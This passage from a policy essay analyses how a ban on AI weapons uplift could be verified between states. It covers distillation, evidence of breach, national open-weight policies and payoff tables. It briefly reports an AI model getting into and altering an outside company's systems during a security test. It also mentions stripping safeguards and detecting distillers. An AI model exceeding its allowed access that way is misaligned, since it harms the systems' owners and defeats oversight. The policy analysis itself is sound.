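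Many people also see a double standard. They argue that American developers learned from other people's writing without asking, so they have little ground to object when others learn from their models. Lichtenberg (2026), in Fortune, placed Anthropic's accusations within a long debate about where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic itself agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books it had downloaded.

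This is a good objection to treating distillation as wrong in itself, but it doesn't excuse using stolen credit cards or secretly forwarding customers' data. It also has little bearing on weapons, because a model can be dangerous or harmless whether its training data was bought honestly or obtained through large-scale fraud. A weapons ban should therefore regulate what the published model can do, and leave false accounts to criminal and commercial law.

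### Which state would be in breach

Suppose a company in state X runs a closed model with good filters. A company in state Y uses false accounts to collect the model's answers on programming and mathematics, trains its own model on them and publishes the weights. Testers then find that the published model's uplift exceeds *T*.

State Y is in breach of the release claim wherever the model's abilities came from, so X doesn't need to prove distillation. If the model stays below *T* as published and exceeds it only after someone removes its safeguards for less than *c*, Y has breached the worst-case claim instead.

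State X has probably kept the ban, because its model gave no help with weapons. But if weapons-relevant answers got past the filters and themselves amounted to material help, X breached the ban through its closed model, even though Y's fraud would explain how it happened. If the published model stays below *T* even at the agreed budget, neither state is in breach, even if Y's company took millions of answers.

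A treaty could upset this division by defining distilled models as derivatives. A section of the Senate's proposed defence bill does this for military purchasing. Zhou reports that it would bar certain Chinese models and any model substantially derived from them, including by distillation. That definition makes sense for a buyer who distrusts the source. But if a weapons ban used it and held the first developer's state responsible for derivatives, the United States would be answerable for Chinese models distilled from Claude. American accusations of distillation would then be evidence of American responsibility, so officials would have good reason to stop making them.

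A fairer rule would give X a limited duty to keep its filters working, act against any bulk collection it finds, and warn Y. Anthropic believes, based on its own research, that harmless answers can pass on dangerous abilities, so it would be hard for the company to refuse this duty by calling the result unforeseeable.

### What each state could show the other

The United States could show China the accounts involved, the dates, the payment records and samples of the requests. China would have to trust that an American company had not altered these records, and the company would reveal customers' data and its detection methods. A neutral examiner could reduce both problems. Even perfect logs would prove only that someone collected the model's answers. But where a laboratory used Claude to write its training software, as Anthropic says SenseTime did, the logs might also show what happened to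 the answers.

The American company could link the answers to a particular student model by planting unusual but harmless phrases in its replies to suspected accounts, then checking whether the published model reproduces them. A match would suggest that the replies ended up in the student model's training data, but it would not show who collected them, because vendors resell transcripts and users post answers online.

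The most useful number for the ban would be how many of the collected answers concerned weapons. A closed developer could run its own filters over the stored exchanges, report the total, and give the examiner a sample to check. Anthropic's February and September reports do not include this figure.

China could offer its developer's training records. Inspectors could search the declared data for Claude's answers, then rerun part of the training from a saved copy of the model and check whether they get nearly the same weights. If the developer had left out important data, the weights should differ. The method is promising but largely untried on frontier models, and few companies would willingly show a rival's government their training data.

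Defences against distillation could also hinder verification. An inspector who sends a closed model thousands of similar questions looks much like a distiller. According to The Next Web, the September advisory suggests that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. A foreign inspector who received altered answers could unknowingly underestimate the model's abilities, so the states would need to register inspectors' accounts and exempt them.

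## How governments promote open-weight developers while making weapons commitments

Two governments could easily register inspectors' accounts if both wanted strict checks, but governments' treatment of open-weight models so far suggests that they might not. The United States, China and several European countries have all recognised that AI could help people build weapons, yet they also help their own developers publish weights. A government that relies on open models to win foreign customers has less reason to search those models thoroughly for breaches.

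### American promotion of open weights

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration called for "leading open models founded on American values" and argued that such models have geostrategic value because they could become global standards in business and research (FedScoop, 2025). Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) describes this support as unexpected, since some officials thought China was already benefiting from knowledge that Americans shared.

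The same plan asked CAISI to evaluate frontier models for risks involving cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In September 2025 Trump also told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system. (That proposal was about AI as a tool for inspectors, not about inspecting AI models.)

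The US government has continued to support open models, though not uniformly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the country needed more open models to push back against Chinese AI (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). But the White House's list of 15 technologies critical to national security does not include open-weight AI (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*).

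### A review that leaves out open weights

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which set up a voluntary review of frontier models. The director of the National Security Agency decides, using classified tests, how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence for publishing a model.

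The tests cover only cyber ability. A model that could help someone grow a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify for review, so the review could support at most the cyber part of a compliance statement.

Officials presented the detailed framework to AI companies at a private meeting on 4 August. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that they had exempted open-weight models but were considering adding them later. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, also reported the exemption. According to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, the review applies to closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, but might be extended to open ones if their abilities jump. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, the framework includes a clause that it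 should not be read as restricting open models after their release.

That clause is a small concession, because nobody can recall published weights. The pre-release exemption matters much more, because it excludes the models for which early testing would be most useful. A fix can reach every copy of these models only if testing finds the problem before publication.

The White House doesn't plan to publish the framework either. Mitchell quotes Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who accepts that the government may have good reasons to classify the tests but sees none for hiding how the programme works. Under a treaty, this secrecy would cause the same problem as OpenAI's unpublished "High" threshold, because China couldn't tell what passing the tests meant.

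National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was almost certainly talking about software, not AI models, when he told reporters in July that the June order "also includes open-source scanning and deconfliction". Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026), which reported the remark, linked it to open AI models, which would seem to contradict the exemption. But his wording closely matches another part of the order, which creates a clearinghouse that "coordinates and deconflicts scanning for software vulnerabilities". The government launched this clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on the day Cairncross spoke, and Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) lists "open-source software partners" among its members. In The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, Cairncross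 describes its work as finding and patching flaws. Gold Eagle may make software safer from AI-assisted attacks, but it doesn't test model weights.

### Restrictions on Chinese models that officials dropped

The administration has twice considered and then dropped restrictions on Chinese open models. In the summer of 2025, the Commerce Department circulated draft rules within the government that would have used its powers over technology supply chains against these models, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). Officials also considered putting several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, issuing a public warning about them, and making American companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches. Other officials, who worried about stifling innovation, stopped all four efforts.

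The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 reopened the argument. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises a New York Times report that Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles spent weeks debating responses, including sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. After an outcry from Silicon Valley, they turned instead to making American models more competitive.

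Companies on both sides had money at stake. The Decoder reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell closed models, pressed for restrictions on security grounds, while Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta organised against them. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competitors. OpenAI told the Times that open and closed models both have a role and that Chinese progress is a reason for a national framework.

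In a letter to Lutnick on 29 July, Republican Senator Tom Cotton (2026) proposed stricter controls on advanced chips, a ban on Chinese models for all government contractors, and active support for an American open ecosystem. He cited an estimate that nearly 80 percent of US start-ups build on Chinese models, and wanted foreign customers to build on American ones so that the United States could set "standards, norms, and dependencies".

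The letter is about dependence, insecure code and hidden backdoors. It doesn't mention biological or chemical weapons, and the reports on the dropped measures don't suggest that weapons assistance was the main concern. Cotton also wrote that auditing open weights for backdoors gives only limited assurance, and a Chinese official could say the same about an American compliance statement.

### American policy in December 2026

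The June order remains in force, and the government has announced no change that would extend the review to open-weight models. No federal rule requires an American developer to test a model before publishing its weights. The Defense Department bars its staff and contractors from using DeepSeek, but companies that don't do government work can generally use Chinese open models. Zhou found in mid-October that the executive branch had issued no comprehensive policy on distillation.

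The Entity List restricts what Americans may send to a company but doesn't stop them from downloading what the company has published, so it might do less than its supporters hope. American programmers still use models from Z.AI, which was added to the list in January 2025, when it was called Zhipu.

The strictest new measure, a rule that took effect on 19 November, requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule may slow the training of future Chinese models but has no effect on weights already public. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, partly because they lower costs, according to Dille's *Trade group urges lawmakers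 to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (2026).

### Open source as Chinese strategy

China's support for open source is older and more systematic. Its 2021 five-year plan was the first to mention open source. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines on spreading AI through the economy. The guidelines call for internationally influential open-source projects and encourage universities to give students credit for open-source contributions.

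China also presents open models as a way to help poorer countries. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for making AI technology available under open-source terms. It also urges countries to stop terrorists and organised criminals from misusing AI, but does not explain what to do if a terrorist downloads an open model. A Chinese action plan from July 2025 comes a little closer to addressing this problem by proposing safety guidelines for open-source communities.

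In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, writes that it appeals to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of leaving it to a few American companies. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan was probably objecting mainly to American chip controls, but a treaty that delayed open releases would face the same complaint.

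The strategy has won users. Chinese open models' share of use rose from 1.2 percent in late 2024 to nearly 30 percent in August 2025, according to a report cited by SpaceDaily. The report is by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. OpenRouter's customers are mostly programmers who shop around, so the figure probably overstates the models' share of all AI use. China had little need to force this growth, since the models are cheap or free. One American entrepreneur told AFP that using Alibaba's Qwen models saved the business $400,000 a year.

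Chinese commentators have used American disagreements to argue for openness. In late July, more than 20 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter against "premature restrictions" on open weights. *Nvidia and 20-plus companies warn against 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models* (Su, 2026), an opinion piece in the state-owned Global Times, sided with the companies and contrasted them with a US government it portrayed as intent on containment.

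Experts in China do discuss the risks of open models. *Beyond Kimi K3* (2026), a podcast from CISS, a security-policy centre at Tsinghua University, examines how far open models can count as global public goods and the governance problems that arise as they become more powerful. It also covers the value of third-party evaluation and a "worrying turn" towards closed benchmarks. The concern about closed benchmarks is hard to apply to a weapons ban, because testers can't safely publish detailed questions about weapons.

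In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments, one of which was to test their models for dangers. The Chinese government's safety framework warns about weapons knowledge and open release, but it is only guidance. The closest thing to an official limit is the draft export control of October 2026 on AI for generating malware and finding software flaws. It could become China's first real restriction on open release if the final version applies to weights that anyone can download. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro within weeks of the proposal.

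### Europe and smaller producers

France has backed Mistral, Europe's best-known open-weight developer, with money and diplomacy. The state investment bank Bpifrance took part in the company's first funding round in 2023. Later that year France, Germany and Italy argued against binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. They got only part of what they wanted, since the Act exempts open models from some duties but not from those on systemic risk. Mistral signed the Act's voluntary code of practice in 2025.

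Other governments pay for open models directly. Abu Dhabi's government funds the institute that publishes the Falcon models. In Switzerland, two public universities and the national supercomputing centre released a model called Apertus in 2025, together with details of its training data.

Several of these governments have also recognised the danger that a weapons ban would address. In Seoul in May 2024, France, Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and more than 20 other countries signed a ministerial statement on AI safety. In it, they recognised that models could pose severe risks by meaningfully helping non-state actors develop or use chemical or biological weapons. China did not sign. The ministers planned to work on shared risk thresholds, but they created no duties and no way to check whether anyone was acting on the statement.

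A smaller producer may find strict checks easier to accept than the leading ones do. In late 2025, Hürriyet Daily News ranked Mistral far behind DeepSeek and Qwen in use. If Mistral's models are also less capable, a threshold *T* set near the frontier would rarely block a French release but might delay a Chinese or American one. European enthusiasm for strict tests is therefore weak evidence of how France would behave if Mistral caught up.

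### The incentive problem as a payoff table

In this example with invented numbers, states X and Y each choose strict or lax rules for their own open-weight developers. If only one state is strict, its developers release later or hold back their best models, and market share worth 3 units moves to the other state. If both make the same choice, no market share moves. Each lax state's models also help attackers, whose attacks reduce each state's result by 2 units. In each cell, X's result comes first.

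| | Y is strict | Y is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **X is strict** | 0, 0 | −5, +1 |
| **X is lax** | +1, −5 | −4, −4 |

If Y is strict, X gets 1 by being lax and 0 by being strict. If Y is lax, X gets −4 by being lax and −5 by being strict. X does better with lax rules either way, and so does Y. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both choose lax rules and get −4, although each would get 0 if both were strict.

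Let *m* be the market share that a state gains or protects by being lax, and *h* the harm its own models do to it. The state does better with lax rules whenever *m* is greater than *h*, as it is here, where *m* is 3 and *h* is 2. The harm to the other state doesn't affect this choice. The problem is worse because companies feel a lost sale within weeks, whereas an attack may never come or may be impossible to trace to a particular model.

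A state that promotes open-weight developers might still sign a ban, since signing doesn't constrain it until someone checks compliance. It would then prefer a weak form of the release claim, in which models are tested with their refusals switched on and the threshold is high. The American review is weak in some similar ways, because it is voluntary, secret and limited to closed models.

### When both states fear the same attackers

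The table changes if the harm is large and both states share it. *Chipping Away at Chinese AI Risks* (Uren, 2026) distinguishes two dangers that the Trump administration has been trying to address, that China will have powerful AI and that everyone will have powerful hacking tools. An American government worried mainly about China gains little from a joint ban, but one worried about hackers and terrorists shares an interest with Beijing.

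Attackers also need only one good model. Suppose the first lax state's models do 5 units of harm to each state, and the second state's add just 1, because attackers already have most of what they want. Market share is still worth 3 units.

| | Y is strict | Y is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **X is strict** | 0, 0 | −8, −2 |
| **X is lax** | −2, −8 | −6, −6 |

X now does better by being strict if Y is strict. If Y is lax, X is still better off lax, because by being strict it would lose customers and prevent very little harm. It is therefore stable for both states to be strict, but also for both to be lax. Shared fear is not enough to make both strict, because each state also needs to believe that the other will be.

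If X thinks Y will be strict with probability *p*, strict rules give X an average of −8(1 − *p*), and lax rules give −2*p* − 6(1 − *p*). Strict rules are better when *p* is above one half, so even imperfect verification could give a state enough confidence to choose them. If the market share were worth 4 instead of 3, *p* would have to exceed three quarters. Verification must therefore improve as open models become more commercially valuable.

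This helps explain how governments of open-weight developers could both want verification and resist it. X wants good evidence about Y's models, but inspections of X's own models may delay a release. A reciprocal arrangement would bring both the evidence and the inspections. Because the states would face this choice repeatedly, X could also respond to a lax release from Y by relaxing its own rules. That threat would deter some cheating, but carrying it out would add to the dangerous weights in circulation.

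Governments probably find it easier to share a fear of biological weapons than a fear of hacking. A contagious disease crosses borders whatever its maker intended, whereas a criminal group can choose to attack companies in only one country. Roytburg reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed to the UN Security Council in September that countries begin with small agreements they could all accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build ways to verify them. Trump had told the General Assembly a day earlier that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

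### When buyers ask for tests

Market access could change the payoffs in the first table even without shared fear. In that table, a state does 1 unit better with lax rules, whatever its rival does. If cloud companies, government buyers and foreign customers refused untested models, and this lowered a lax state's payoff by more than 1 unit, strict rules would become the better choice.

Many buyers now want a model that no foreign government can switch off. After the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June, Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* described renewed demands abroad for "AI sovereignty". Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department official quoted in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), expected much of the world to lean, at least on the margin, towards Chinese open-weight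 models. A requirement to test models before release wouldn't let a government switch them off, but these buyers may not trust the United States to stop at testing.

Access conditions would also have to apply to someone who pays, because people who download a model for free lose nothing if its developer fails a test. Hosting companies are easier to influence. Kimi K3's licence requires a separate agreement from hosts with revenue above $20 million a year. If those hosts could offer only tested models, Moonshot, the developer, would have a direct commercial reason to cooperate.

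### Open models as a security asset

Many people in the industry think lax rules also have benefits. Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, made this case to the Security Council, citing the company's use of a Chinese open model after the July attack. He thinks control of AI by a few companies and countries is more dangerous than powerful AI itself. Nvidia launched an alliance for open security tools that grew to more than 230 members, according to The Decoder.

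In the tables, this benefit would reduce *h*. The reduction could be considerable for cyberattacks, because defenders can use the same model to find and fix flaws. The reduction is much smaller for biology, because a laboratory may use an open model to design a vaccine quickly, but making and distributing it still takes months. The argument also supports open release more than it supports release without tests. Hugging Face's staff would have been no worse off if evaluators had spent an extra month testing the model before its weights came out.

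Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority, since most capable open-weight models are now Chinese. This policy would let Washington pursue market share and safety together. It should help ordinary users, who mostly use whichever model is good and convenient. It would do less to stop attackers, who can choose the most dangerous model available even if it has 1 percent of the market.

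The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a legal safe harbour for open weights, which would protect companies from liability if they meet set conditions. If one condition were testing the model with its safeguards removed, developers would have their own reason to run such worst-case tests, which few have published.

### The same review for open and closed models

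Mark MacCarthy argues in Tech Policy Press that publishing a model's weights shouldn't excuse its developer from reducing risks. He uses the example of Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got into an outside company's systems and altered them during a security test. Meta plans to publish the weights of a newer version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason to exempt it from the same rigorous testing just because anyone will be able to download it.

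This is persuasive, and the case for reviewing the open model is even stronger for weapons assistance because Meta couldn't withdraw the model. But the review would also have to cover stripped and fine-tuned versions.

MacCarthy also wants the United States to make compliance with its safety protocols a condition of market access for every model, foreign or domestic. MacCarthy argues that the United States gives up an incentive for China to cooperate by exempting open models. In the first table, such a condition would add a penalty for being lax. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted by Axios, says a voluntary scheme was never the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen, so the condition would need a law or a binding rule. Two other experts told Axios that the current exemption may help Chinese developers, because many of the best open models are Chinese.

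### Testing and restricting foreign models

*Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security article by a former State Department official who led the department's AI diplomacy, takes a harder line. It argues that the US government should quickly test Chinese models and publish the results, turn the tests into standards, and then restrict models that fail. It opposes an immediate ban because a ban could not recall weights already downloaded and would look arbitrary without published evidence. It estimates that a robust testing operation at CAISI would cost about $60 million a year.

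The standards would begin as voluntary guidance, as some federal security standards did before they became conditions of defence contracts. Later, the Commerce Department could use its supply-chain powers to stop American firms from hosting particular models. It has already used these powers against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky and against Chinese technology in internet-connected cars.

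The article also gives an inside view of how politics can delay the publication of test results. CAISI examined DeepSeek R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the government for months because the Commerce Department's leaders couldn't decide what to do. By contrast, Britain and the United States published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 within days. A treaty would therefore need fixed dates for publishing results, so that neither government could hold back an awkward one.

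Governments are right to gather evidence before imposing restrictions, and other countries would find joint tests by several governments harder to dismiss as protectionism. But the proposed standards cover jailbreaks, hijacked agents, backdoors and agreement with a foreign adversary's ideology, not uplift. China would never accept the ideological test, and a developer could meet every standard with a model that helps people make weapons once someone has removed its refusals.

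The restrictions also have to exempt models that pass safety tests. Cotton's contractor ban would exclude Chinese models based on their origin, so Moonshot could not escape it by making Kimi safer. The Just Security article would count any model that met the standards as safe, which preserves the incentive to meet them, but it also urges the United States to "degrade" China's AI developers through chip controls and sanctions. Officials in Beijing might therefore conclude that passing the tests would bring them little. They could also fairly ask that American open models take the same tests, which Washington does not yet require.
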